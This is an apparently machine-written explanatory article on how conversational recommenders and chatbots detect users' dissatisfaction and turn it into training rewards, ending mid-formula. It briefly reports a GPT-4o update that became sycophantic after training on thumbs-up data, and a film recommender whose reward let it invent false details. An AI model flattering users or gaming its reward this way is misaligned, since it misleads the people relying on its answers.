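# How conversational agents and recommenders learn from users' negative reactions

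## What it means to learn from a bad reaction

A conversational recommender system is a program that helps people find things, such as films, restaurants or shoes, through dialogue. Suppose a user asks for a light film and the system suggests a romantic comedy. The user answers, "No, not another one of those." The system then suggests an animated adventure, and the user either accepts it or closes the app.

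The refusal is evidence that the suggestion was poor, but it doesn't establish why. "Those" could mean romantic comedies, films with that lead actor, or films the user has already seen. To learn from the refusal, the system has to recognise that something went wrong, guess what it was, and use that guess to change a later choice.

*A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues, 2020) defines a conversational recommender system as software that supports its users "in achieving recommendation-related goals through a multi-turn dialogue". A turn is one message from the user or the system, and a reaction is the user's turn after a system turn. The definition covers typed text, speech, buttons and gestures. It excludes a voice assistant that answers one request for a restaurant and then loses track of the conversation, since a complaint is of little use to a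 system that cannot follow it up.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-down or a click on "not interested". Implicit feedback is a judgment the system infers from what the user says or does next, such as rephrasing the request, correcting the answer or leaving. By these definitions, the film user's refusal is implicit. Any person would understand it, but the user wrote a sentence instead of pressing a button, so some component has to infer the judgment from the words.

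Researchers differ on what counts as explicit feedback. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) counts purchases as well as ratings. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system at Meta, counts a typed request for "less clickbait".

Feedback buttons give a clear signal, but few users press them, and asking for a rating after every turn would disrupt the conversation. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) give this disruption as their reason for collecting implicit feedback from chat logs instead.

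Leaving is harder to interpret than almost anything a user says. Someone who closes a film app after the second suggestion may be watching the film or may have gone to bed. Burke faced this problem in *Semantic ratings and heuristic similarity for collaborative filtering*, which used three years of logs from Entree, a restaurant guide that went on the web in July 1996. Entree showed a restaurant and offered buttons for something cheaper, quieter, livelier and so on. Burke scored a click on "cheaper" as a negative rating and the restaurant at which the session ended as a positive one, but conceded that the user might have quit in frustration. For this reason, one version of the scoring gave the last restaurant 0.8 instead of 1.

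Almost 80% of the ratings in Entree's logs were negative. This figure is a poor measure of the guide's quality, because nearly every click that moved the dialogue forward counted as a rejection. People steer this kind of conversation by rejecting suggestions, so a system that treated each rejection as a serious failure would misjudge most of its successful dialogues.

### Reinforcement learning in the film dialogue

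In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Sun and Zhang applied it to a restaurant adviser in *Conversational Recommender System* (2018), and their terms fit the film dialogue closely.

The *state* is the system's description of the dialogue so far. After the refusal, it includes the request for something light and the rejected romantic comedy. Sun and Zhang's state was a set of probabilities for each attribute of a restaurant, such as its city, cuisine or price range, which a neural network updated after every user message. It therefore held the system's uncertain estimates of what the user wanted, not the user's words.

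An *action* is what the system does next. It can ask a question ("Animated or live action?") or recommend a title. In the film conversations that *When and How to Ask* (2026) analyses, questions about attributes such as genre are more common in the early turns, and specific titles grow more common as the user's wishes become clearer.

The *reward* is a number that the system receives after each action, here derived from the user's reaction. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action given the state, usually by assigning each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the dialogue with later ones counting for less:

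$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, the reward is 10 for an accepted film, −1 for a question or a rejected film, and −5 when the user gives up, with $\gamma$ set to 0.9. If the user rejects the romantic comedy and accepts the animated film, the return from the first suggestion is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If the user rejects the first film and gives up at the second, it is −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5. With $\gamma$ at 0, the first suggestion would have a return of −1 in both dialogues, so the training signal would not distinguish a harmless miss from one that began to drive the user away.

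The return also determines when a question is worth the delay. Suppose an answer to "Animated or live action?" would make the next suggestion certain to please. Asking first then returns −1 + 0.9 × 10, which is again 8. Suggesting a film at once returns 10 if the film pleases. If it doesn't, the average return is 1.25, assuming half of disappointed users give up at the second attempt. With these figures, the system should guess only when it is at least 77% sure of the film, and should otherwise ask. This threshold follows from the chosen rewards rather than being programmed directly, and would change with them.

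To find such a policy, the system tries different actions, partly at random. Training then makes the actions that preceded high returns more probable and the others less probable. Sun and Zhang warn that learning can fail completely if it starts from random parameters, so they first trained their network to imitate a hand-written rule of asking about all five attributes before recommending anything.

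Further training taught the network to stop asking sooner. With simulated users, it succeeded in 85.0% of dialogues and took 3.7 turns on average, compared with 84.4% and 4.4 turns for the rule. Sun and Zhang then had crowd workers play the user in 104 dialogues for each version. The network found the target restaurant 30 times and the rule 23 times, a difference that could easily be chance. But the network's drop from 85% success with simulated users to 29% with crowd workers is too large to be chance. It is an early warning about relying on simulated users, which in this study were always cooperative and always knew what they wanted.

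### Where a reaction leaves its trace

A user's complaint, such as "Not another one of those", can change the rest of the current conversation, a stored profile of that user, or the model's weights, the numerical parameters used to produce every user's answers.

Within the conversation, a refusal takes effect immediately. It stays in the text or state the system uses to work out its next turn, and is lost when the conversation ends. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a product that works partly this way. The user marks products as "Not interested" or "More like this" while the search is still running, and the search adapts. A mistake at this level does little harm. If the system takes "those" to mean all comedies, one person gets a few gloomy suggestions and can object in the next turn. Burke's Entree had only this kind of memory, since it kept no record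 that would let it recognise a returning visitor.

A dislike stored in a profile lasts beyond a single conversation. In the Meta system that Xu and colleagues describe, a language model adds each complaint to a written profile of the user's interests and dislikes, merging duplicates and removing contradictions. A smaller model then scores candidate posts for the user's feed against this profile, and the system drops any post that scores below a threshold. The dislike takes effect almost as fast as it would within a conversation. If the film user's profile wrongly says "dislikes comedies", comedies will stop appearing, and the user may never notice they are missing. The error harms only that user, who can correct it by editing the profile.

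Weights change more slowly, because each update needs a batch of data, a training run and a deployment. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, updates its models unusually quickly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its code-suggestion model and collect the reactions for the next training step. They contrast this with providers who release a new model every few months. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the cycle for the company's coding agent takes about five hours, including tests for regressions, and uses billions of tokens of user interaction. Even at that speed, a weight update comes too late to help the film user that evening, and a single refusal has little effect on it.

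A weight update changes the model for all its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal when training an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this made the model noticeably more inclined to flatter and agree. The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it started a rollback that took about 24 hours. Until then, the fault affected ChatGPT's users in general, including those who had never rated a response.

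A lesson can reach many users without any change to the model's weights if those users share one memory. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) test a product of this kind that their own firm sells. After each task, the agent writes a short rule into a store that other agents can read. On simulated bank customer-service tasks, a right-or-wrong verdict after each attempt raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent without the memory, and full corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The verdicts were always right, unlike users' reactions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally for using memory to learn from feedback while leaving the base model unchanged. A false rule in a shared store can mislead as many people as a bad weight update, but an operator can delete the rule far more easily than undo part of a training run.

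Where a system should apply a reaction therefore depends on whether other users would share it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model sort complaints from real conversations by whether they would hold for everyone who asked the same question. The model put 47.9% in that group, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the 165 decisions they checked. One complaint outside the group came from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and only afterwards said that it should be vegan. The film user's weariness with romantic comedies is also specific to that user, so it belongs in the conversation or perhaps in the profile. If the system had offered a three-hour war drama as a light film, the complaint would have applied to anyone who asked for a light film.

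### Why designers want live reactions

Recommendations are usually based on past behaviour, but that record can be missing or misleading. Jannach and colleagues note that a shop may have no relevant record of someone shopping for a smartphone, and that some people work out what they want only as they see the options. Gao, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems*, add that even a long record can mislead, because people regret some of their choices and their tastes change. The film user's history may well be full of romantic comedies, which would explain both why the system suggested one and why the user was tired of them.

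Paid annotators can supply many judgments, but they don't have the need that the system is trying to meet. An annotator can say which of two film suggestions sounds better without having to watch the film. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for training on ordinary conversations because they carry each user's own history and changing demands, though its experiments also showed that the data need heavy filtering. Simulated users have a similar weakness to annotators, as Jackson and colleagues suggest when they remark that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer.

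Some evidence suggests that users' complaints contain information that models cannot supply themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and asked two models to repair them, with and without a simulated user's complaint. The complaint raised the larger model's repair rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. The gains were similar on real conversations, but the measure of success there agreed only weakly with human annotators, so the planted errors provide better evidence. The study also found that a language model acting as evaluator often preferred the unrepaired answer. This could help explain Liu and colleagues' mixed results a year earlier, when using the content of complaints improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

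### From critiquing to language models

Jannach and colleagues trace the idea to the late 1970s, when Rich envisioned a computerised librarian that would ask readers about their personality and tastes. Critiquing, in which the system shows an item early and the user answers with a ready-made complaint such as "cheaper", came out of database research in 1982. *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (2021) names FindMe, the project behind Entree, as the first recommender built on it. Users of these systems could object only in ways the designers had foreseen, and Gao and colleagues note that the systems answered every objection with another item, whether or not they had good grounds for choosing it. Reinforcement learning offered a way for systems to decide when to ask a question instead. Lin and colleagues found only a few papers on reinforcement-learned recommenders between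 2005 and 2017 and a marked increase from 2018, the year of Sun and Zhang's restaurant adviser. Language models then did away with the fixed list of complaints. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Mahmud, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the move from hand-written dialogue flows to open-ended conversation, in which users can turn down a film in their own words.

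## Detecting dissatisfaction during a conversation

The judge is the component that classifies the system's last turn as good, bad or unclear, based on the user's reaction and usually some of the dialogue before it. Some judges are little more than a list of swear words, and others are large language models with a page of instructions. All of them make mistakes, partly because some users write nothing that shows their dissatisfaction.

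### The forms a negative reaction takes

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts complaints to chatbots into four kinds, shown in the first four rows below. The last two rows add reactions that matter especially to recommenders. The examples are invented.

| Reaction | Example | What it tells the system |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I said a *light* film." | The turn missed the request |
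| Saying the answer is wrong | "That's not right." | Something is wrong, but not what |
| Saying how to correct it | "No, I meant the 1994 version." | What a better answer would contain |
| Asking for what was missing | "Is it suitable for a six-year-old?" | The answer was on the right lines but incomplete |
| Rejecting the item | "I hated that one." | This film won't do, for a reason still unknown |
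| Going silent or leaving | The user closes the app. | Possibly nothing |

In the study, one author read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with language models, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Of these pieces, 37 were rephrasings, 24 were requests for what was missing, 18 were corrections, 13 were bare statements that the answer was wrong, and only 9 were praise. A second annotator labeled part of the set, and the two annotators' agreement on which turns contained feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

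Cai and Chen (2019), in *Towards a Taxonomy of User Feedback Intents for Conversational Recommendations*, studied 225 dialogues in which one person recommended films to another, and the seeker disliked one suggestion but later accepted a different one. The labels for seekers' reactions included outright rejection (19.2%), having already seen the film (16.3%) and criticism of a feature, such as "That's a bit too scary for me" (11.8%). Seekers also gave further detail about their tastes (11.7%), asked questions about the film (10.9%) and added constraints, such as "I would like something more recent" (8.5%). The remaining reactions reported here were starting a new query (5.2%), responding neutrally (5.1%) and asking for something similar (2.9%).

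Restating the request, in all its forms, made up only 3.5% of the feedback in the conversations with human recommenders, compared with more than a third in the chatbot logs. The human recommenders probably understood the request the first time, and seekers could object to the specific film they suggested. A judge built to detect rephrasing would miss most of the feedback in these conversations.

Cai and Chen also found that 40.5% of the seekers' utterances carried more than one intent. In their published annotations, the *Intent Annotation of Recommendation Dialogue (IARD) Dataset*, a seeker says of *Spaceballs*, "I didn't really like it...I do love 80s movies though". The utterance has two labels, a rejection and an added constraint. A judge that outputs only "bad" discards the constraint, which would help the recommender choose the next film.

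Researchers disagree most about whether leaving a conversation signals dissatisfaction. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing failed agent conversations, treats an abrupt exit as an explicit signal with the same weight as a thumbs-down. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) chose not to use hang-ups as labels, partly because a frustrated caller may stay on the line. Their caution seems right when an exit is the only evidence.

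An exit is easier to interpret when it follows a complaint. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,000 complaints from the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant. More than 83% of the conversations containing these complaints ended immediately after the assistant made a poor attempt to fix the problem.

### Keyword lists and behavioural rules

Hernandez Caralt et al. compared several detectors on the same data, which came from an automated receptionist that books appointments and routes callers. They took 555 conversations from one week of service, and three colleagues labelled each as frustrated or not. The annotators' kappa was only 0.48, so they often disagreed about who was frustrated. After the disagreements were settled, roughly a third of the conversations were labelled frustrated.

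Each detector output a yes or a no. Precision is the share of its yes outputs that were correct, and recall is the share of frustrated conversations it found.

| Detector | Input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | User turns | 100% | 1% |
| Sentiment classifier | Last user turn | 51% | 58% |
| Sentiment classifier | Whole conversation | 34% | 92% |
| Emotion classifier | Last user turn | 45% | 52% |
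| Model trained on dialogue features | Whole conversation | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | Whole conversation | 74% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, two examples | Whole conversation | 92% | 66% |

To detect frustration, the company used a keyword list of insults, profanity and words for negative emotions. The list raised no false alarms but missed 99% of the frustrated callers. User turns averaged about three words. A caller who can only come after six o'clock and has just been offered another afternoon slot tends to repeat "after six" without swearing.

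Rules based on behaviour detect more dissatisfaction than rules based on vocabulary. Hong and colleagues flagged a message as a repeat or a rephrasing if it closely resembled the user's previous one, and as a complaint or dismissal if it matched a set of stock phrases. A language model then checked the matches. Across 40,000 sessions, this method found 10,337 repeats, 4,773 rephrasings, 199 complaints and 187 dismissals, while users clicked "dislike" 65 times.

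Another rule, meant to detect skimming, flagged a turn if the user wrote again within 30 seconds and had spent less than 0.15 seconds per character on the reply. The 30-second limit is the stricter one for replies over 200 characters, and the badly received replies in the test set averaged 836 characters. So in practice the rule flags nearly anyone who answers a long reply within 30 seconds, including users who found what they needed in the first line.

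*TRACE* combines several kinds of evidence into one score. Each signal $s$ has a fixed weight $w_s$ and a confidence, and the score is the largest product of the two:

$$c = \max_s \, (w_s \cdot \text{conf}_s)$$

Explicit signals have a weight of 1.0, strong implicit ones 0.8 and medium ones 0.5. The system investigates a session if it contains an explicit signal or if $c$ reaches 0.7. A medium signal can't reach that threshold, even if its detection is certain. Because the formula takes the largest product instead of a sum, five mild signs of annoyance count for no more than the strongest of them. That is a weakness if frustration builds up gradually, as it did for many of the receptionist's callers.

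### Why sentiment is not satisfaction

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues used a sentiment classifier, which labels text positive or negative, and counted every negative label as frustration. With the whole conversation as input, the classifier found 92% of the frustrated callers, but its precision was 34%, about the same as if it had flagged everyone. One cause was that the receptionist's polite phrases, such as "I'm sorry", made the conversation look negative whatever the caller felt. The emotion classifiers reacted too strongly to "uh" and "ah".

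Better classifiers would not remove the underlying problem, which is that sentiment and satisfaction do not always match in ordinary conversations about films. Sentiment is the attitude a text expresses. *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2023), following earlier work, defines satisfaction as the fulfilment of a user's desire or goal.

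If the system asks, "What did you think of *Spaceballs*?" and the user says, "I hated that film," the question worked, because the system has learned something useful about the user's taste. If the system had just suggested *Spaceballs*, the same words would be a rejection, so distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the system's previous turn.

A false accept, where a judge records a failed turn as a success, is harder to notice than the opposite mistake. For example, a user who has turned down four films might write "thanks anyway" out of politeness, and a judge might count the thanks as approval.

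A reply such as "I have seen that one and enjoyed it" is hard to score, because it shows that the system has understood the user's taste but leaves the user with nothing to watch. Such replies are common. Cai and Chen annotated 336 film dialogues for *Predicting User Intents and Satisfaction with Dialogue-based Conversational Recommendations* (2020). People seeking recommendations said they had already seen the film in 21.1% of utterances and accepted a suggestion in 18.9%.

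Repeated refusals can also be routine. A caller who answers "no" to three appointment times may be busy on those days. Every type of detector that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested, including the language models, had trouble with these long negotiations. A film recommender faces the same difficulty.

Current voice models make little use of tone of voice, which might settle some of these cases in spoken systems. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight models with synthetic speech. Seven detected strong acted anger, but none reported mild frustration in the voice unless the words expressed it too. The researchers could inspect the internal states of two models, and in both they found a trace of the mild frustration that faded before the answer. Real callers may sound different from a synthetic voice, so the test needs repeating with recordings of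 people.

### Estimators trained on labelled dialogues

A trained estimator learns from examples which features of a dialogue are associated with dissatisfaction. The one in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' comparison used ten features, including how closely each user turn resembled the one before it, how much the system repeated itself, and how long the conversation had run. It again classified callers as frustrated or not. Its precision was 78%, well above that of the sentiment classifiers, because it could detect callers who kept asking for the same thing. Its typical error was to miss frustration, and it detected fewer than half of the frustrated callers.

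For conversational recommenders, Siro and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.80 on dissatisfying dialogues. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. Their estimator took as input the ratings of crowd workers, who had read 200 dialogues about films and rated each on aspects such as relevance, efficiency and whether the task was completed. A deployed recommender would first have to produce these ratings itself, which limits the result's practical use. The crowd workers also supplied the satisfaction scores, so the estimator predicts how satisfying an onlooker would find the dialogue.

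Onlookers' satisfaction ratings for single turns correlated most strongly with the relevance of the suggestion (a rank correlation of 0.61). Their ratings for whole dialogues correlated with whether the seeker became interested in a new film (0.62) and whether the task was completed (0.60).

Observers and users can disagree about whether a response was satisfactory. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors against the users' own judgments. The English data were 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. The detectors had to tell from the user's next message whether the previous response had been marked, which was true for 17.8% of messages. Performance was measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing would score 17.8% and a perfect detector 100%. A small trained model scored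 33.1%, and GPT-5.1 scored about 26% with prompting alone.

Also giving GPT-5.1 the assistant's response lowered its score to about 20%, close to chance. In one of its errors, a user building a search feature pasted in the next piece of code, and the model misclassified the change of subject as dissatisfaction.

Some methods detected dissatisfaction better when they compared a message with the user's previous one. Saito and colleagues treated dissatisfied messages as anomalies, and their best anomaly detector's score rose from 20.0% to 32.8% when it had both messages. The gain came mainly from short replies and sudden changes of style, as when a user who had asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop answered the result with "SHORTER". The method missed annoyance expressed through repetition, as when a user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then "5 more".

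The advantage disappeared in Polish, Spanish and Japanese, but with only 20, 6 and 26 dialogues, this could be chance. Even a plain correction doesn't prove that a user is dissatisfied. One Japanese user told the assistant it was wrong and explained which broadcast they meant, but had not marked the answer as dissatisfying.

Labels from users are scarce, and simulated users are a poor substitute. Nair, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, note that language models simulating film seekers accept most suggestions, whereas real users reject nearly half. Dialogues with such simulated users would contain too few rejections for training a detector, and those rejections would probably differ from real ones.

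### Prompted language models

A prompted model needs no training examples. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of frustration, a note on the receptionist's purpose, and the whole conversation, and asked it to answer 1 or 0 for whether the caller was frustrated. It found 96% of the frustrated callers with a precision of 74%. Adding two worked examples raised precision to 92% but cut recall to 66%, so the model flagged fewer callers without performing better overall. Context mattered far more than the examples. When the model had only the caller's last turn, its F1 score, averaged over frustrated and unfrustrated conversations, fell from 0.86 to 0.67. Apart from routine refusals, its main weakness was conversations of three turns or fewer, which contained little evidence.

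These results look much better than GPT-5.1's performance on the ChatGPT dialogues, even though GPT-5.1 is the newer model. Part of the gap arises because the receptionist task covers a whole phone call and the ChatGPT task a single message, but the difference in labels probably matters more. The receptionist's annotators could mark only the frustration that showed in the transcript, and a language model with the same transcript can find the same signs. The ChatGPT users also marked responses that had annoyed them even when they hadn't said so. High accuracy on outside annotators' labels therefore doesn't establish that a model can detect when users are unhappy.

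Some judges predict from the response alone whether the user will like it, so a system could use them to check a suggestion before sending it. Hong and colleagues tested 26 language models on 1,000 well-received and 1,000 badly received answers, and every model's judgements were too favourable. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the good answers and 61.5% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised 11.6% of the bad ones. Many of the bad answers were long-winded or tactless, which the models seem to detect less readily than factual errors.

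Allowing a "neutral" label made the models worse at detecting bad answers, because they used it for the difficult ones. Training improved detection. A model that Hong and colleagues trained on about 17,000 real likes and dislikes recognised 72.4% of the bad answers, but it also wrongly flagged more of the good ones.

Among other things, these judges lack information about the particular user. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 6,474 assistant turns that 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 while planning trips, gifts, recipes or courses of study. They gave a small language model a summary of each user's earlier ratings, including what separated a 3 from a 4 for that person. Its F1 score for dissatisfied turns was 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the best prompted judge without that history. This is an improvement, but the model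 still misjudged a large share of dissatisfied turns.

### Feedback across whole conversations

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed test on ordinary chatbot logs, using the four kinds of complaint from the 2024 taxonomy. They labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people were mostly trying out models, and 34 from WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks. Two annotators both labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a turn contained feedback, 0.74 when they also separated positive from negative, and 0.60 when they named the kind of complaint. A few turns, such as "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", didn't fit a single label.

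More than half of later turns were feedback of some kind, and negative feedback was common among them. Praise was rare throughout. These rates don't necessarily represent all chats, because the LMSYS conversations were ones in which the 2024 study had already found feedback, and a conversation may reach a fifth turn because the first four didn't help.

Liu and colleagues then prompted GPT-4o-mini, with a few worked examples, to find the feedback automatically. It detected the feedback in 69% of three-turn excerpts that ended in a known piece of feedback. On whole conversations, its recall fell to 36%, and its precision was 61%, meaning that 61% of the turns it flagged contained feedback. The prompt from the 2024 study was more precise on the same conversations, at 76%, but found only 27% of the feedback.

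In a separate scoring that also required the detector to tell praise from complaints, the new prompt found 58% of the negative turns, but only 30% of the turns it labeled negative were actually negative. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. By either set, the detector's verdicts are too unreliable to use individually, which is why some systems let a judge abstain or vote several times on the same turn.

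When Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested their original extractor in 2024, it had a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%, but many of its false alarms were debatable. In one conversation, a user asked how the model worked, received a general answer, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The extractor labeled this a request for missing information, while the annotator labeled it a new question.

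Praise was also an unreliable signal. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 prompts that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each collection. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average. When the researchers read them, they found users thanking the model for complying with improper requests, and in the LMSYS data many were encouraging it to go further. A system that repeated whatever earned thanks would learn to comply with some of these requests. Refusals explained few of the complaints, since they made up less than 3% of responses in every group.

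### Training on what the complaints say

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' original requests and fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 examples for each of three conditions. The first condition used randomly chosen requests, and the second used requests that had led to a complaint. The third used the same kind of requests as the second, but GPT-4o-mini was also given the complaint and the original answer.

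The researchers scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. These are the results with WildChat data:

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Fresh, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
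| Fresh, requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave both models their best MT-Bench score but their worst WildBench score of the three training methods. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than it had before this training. With LMSYS data, using the complaints again raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score, left Mistral's unchanged, and lowered both models' WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler method that favours praised responses and discourages criticised ones, without using what the user said. Its results were mixed, and it too lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

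Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the prompts. WildBench prompts average about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 90 for MT-Bench, and tend to state exactly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may follow such instructions less closely.

The training examples could produce this effect because each one paired the original request with an answer that addressed a complaint the user had not yet made. From a complaint like the one about vegan pasta, the model would learn to answer a plain request for pasta with a vegan dish. The automatic detector chose which turns counted as complaints, so its errors went into the training data.

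The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in 2026 that their language-model evaluator was biased against repaired answers. In real conversations where their larger model needed the complaint to repair its answer, the evaluator preferred the repaired version just 34% of the time. Liu and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4, to score answers. But GPT-4 scored both benchmarks, so a general bias against repaired answers would not by itself explain why complaints helped on one and hurt on the other.

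## Turning a reaction into a reward

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, so a judge's verdict of "bad" has to be converted into a number. In the simplest approach, the designers set by hand how much to penalize a rejected film compared with a wasted question or a user who leaves.

### Rewards set by hand

Sun and Zhang gave their restaurant adviser −1 for each question and −10 if the user quit. For a successful recommendation, the reward depended on the position $\tau$ of the right restaurant in a list:

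$$r = 40 \times \frac{31 - \tau}{30}$$

The system earned 40 points if the restaurant was ranked first, about 21 if it was fifteenth and just over 1 if it was thirtieth. If the restaurant was missing or ranked below thirtieth, the system received −10, the same as if the user had quit the conversation. The dialogue then ended, so the system had only one chance to recommend.

*Estimation–Action–Reflection* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2020) lets the system try again after the user rejects a list of recommendations. A rejected list receives only the penalty that applies to every turn, and the dialogue can continue for up to 15 turns. The rejection also changes the recommender's estimate of the user's tastes.

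| Event | Sun and Zhang | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each further turn | −1 | −0.1 |
| User likes the attribute asked about | No bonus | +0.1 |
| User rejects the suggestions | −10, and the dialogue ends | Turn cost only |
| User quits | −10 | −0.3 |
| User accepts a suggestion | Up to +40 | +1 |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.7 |

The two scales are easier to compare when measured against the penalty for one turn. In Sun and Zhang's system, a success offsets the penalty for up to 40 turns, and the penalty when a user quits equals that of 10 turns. In Lei and colleagues' system, the figures are 10 and 3 turns. Their system also gives a bonus when a user answers "yes" to a question, which cancels the penalty for that turn.

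The discount factor further penalizes waiting. At 0.7, postponing an acceptance by one turn cuts its value by 30%, nearly three times the explicit turn penalty. (The formula printed in the paper shrinks the early rewards instead of the late ones, but the text describes the usual kind of discounting.) Under Sun and Zhang's milder discount, one more question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success from 50% to at least about 54%, assuming the right restaurant would be at the top of the list. When they raised the maximum reward for success, the conversations grew longer.

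Rewards for free-form conversation are harder to write. In *User Simulator Assisted Open-ended Conversational Recommendation System*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a film recommender on ReDial, a collection of about 10,000 film conversations between crowd workers. The part that chose films received 5 points for a film the simulated user liked and 0 for one the user disliked. The researchers describe the reward for a disliked film as negative, but it deducted no points. ReDial would have offered few refusals to learn from anyway, since the people seeking recommendations liked more than 95% of the films mentioned.

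The system's sentence-writing component received 1 point for making a recommendation, 5 for using an informative word and −5 for repeating a template. Together the rewards raised the share of simulated dialogues with a suitable recommendation from 26.7% to 50.5%. However, any word counted as informative if it wasn't on a list of uninformative ones, so a false detail could earn the same 5 points as a true one. For example, the trained system recommended *The Naked Gun* as a funny film "with Jennifer Lawrence", who isn't in it.

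### Which turn caused the complaint

Suppose the film recommender asks "Animated or live action?", suggests a romantic comedy that the user rejects, and then suggests one more film. The rewards are the invented ones used earlier: 10 for an accepted film, −1 for a question or a rejected film, −5 when the user gives up, and a discount factor of 0.9. Each turn then has the following return, depending on how the dialogue ends:

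| System's turn | Return if the user gives up | Return if the user accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Question | −5.95 | 6.2 |
| Romantic comedy | −5.5 | 8 |
| Last film | −5 | 10 |

Sun and Zhang's training method, like that of Lei and colleagues, adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to its return. In the failed dialogue, the harmless question receives the largest penalty. In the successful one, training makes the rejected recommendation of a romantic comedy more likely, because the dialogue later succeeded. These errors tend to cancel over many dialogues, since useful questions precede more successes than useless ones do, but canceling them takes a lot of data.

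When the only reward comes at the end of an interaction, it is hard to assign credit to individual steps. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) warns that training then gives the last step too much credit or the important earlier decisions too little. Rewards after each turn can help. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) notes that the return for the whole dialogue is the same whether the rewards are given turn by turn or added up and given at the end. However, the sum doesn't show which turn went wrong.

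To judge a reply fairly, a system would try several replies at the same point and compare what followed. *MICA* (2026), which concerns emotional-support dialogues, explains that this is impractical at every turn because each reply leads to a different conversation, which then needs its own set of alternatives. Four replies at each of ten turns would produce more than a million conversations. A model can instead learn to predict the return from each point, but its errors can build up over a long dialogue. *MICA* combines the return to the end of the dialogue with the immediate reward, and compares each with the results of other dialogues.

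The user's next message is a signal that is easier to collect. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train customer-service agents. The method scores the message +1 if the user confirms something, supplies requested information or closes the conversation. It scores the message −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges the solution or changes their mind, and 0 if the message is vague or malformed. The score applies to everything the agent did since the user's previous message, including any tool use.

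Training then combines this score with the success or failure of the whole task. For dialogue $k$ and the agent's turn $q$, the training signal is

$$A_{k,q} = A_k^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_{k,q}^{\text{reaction}}$$

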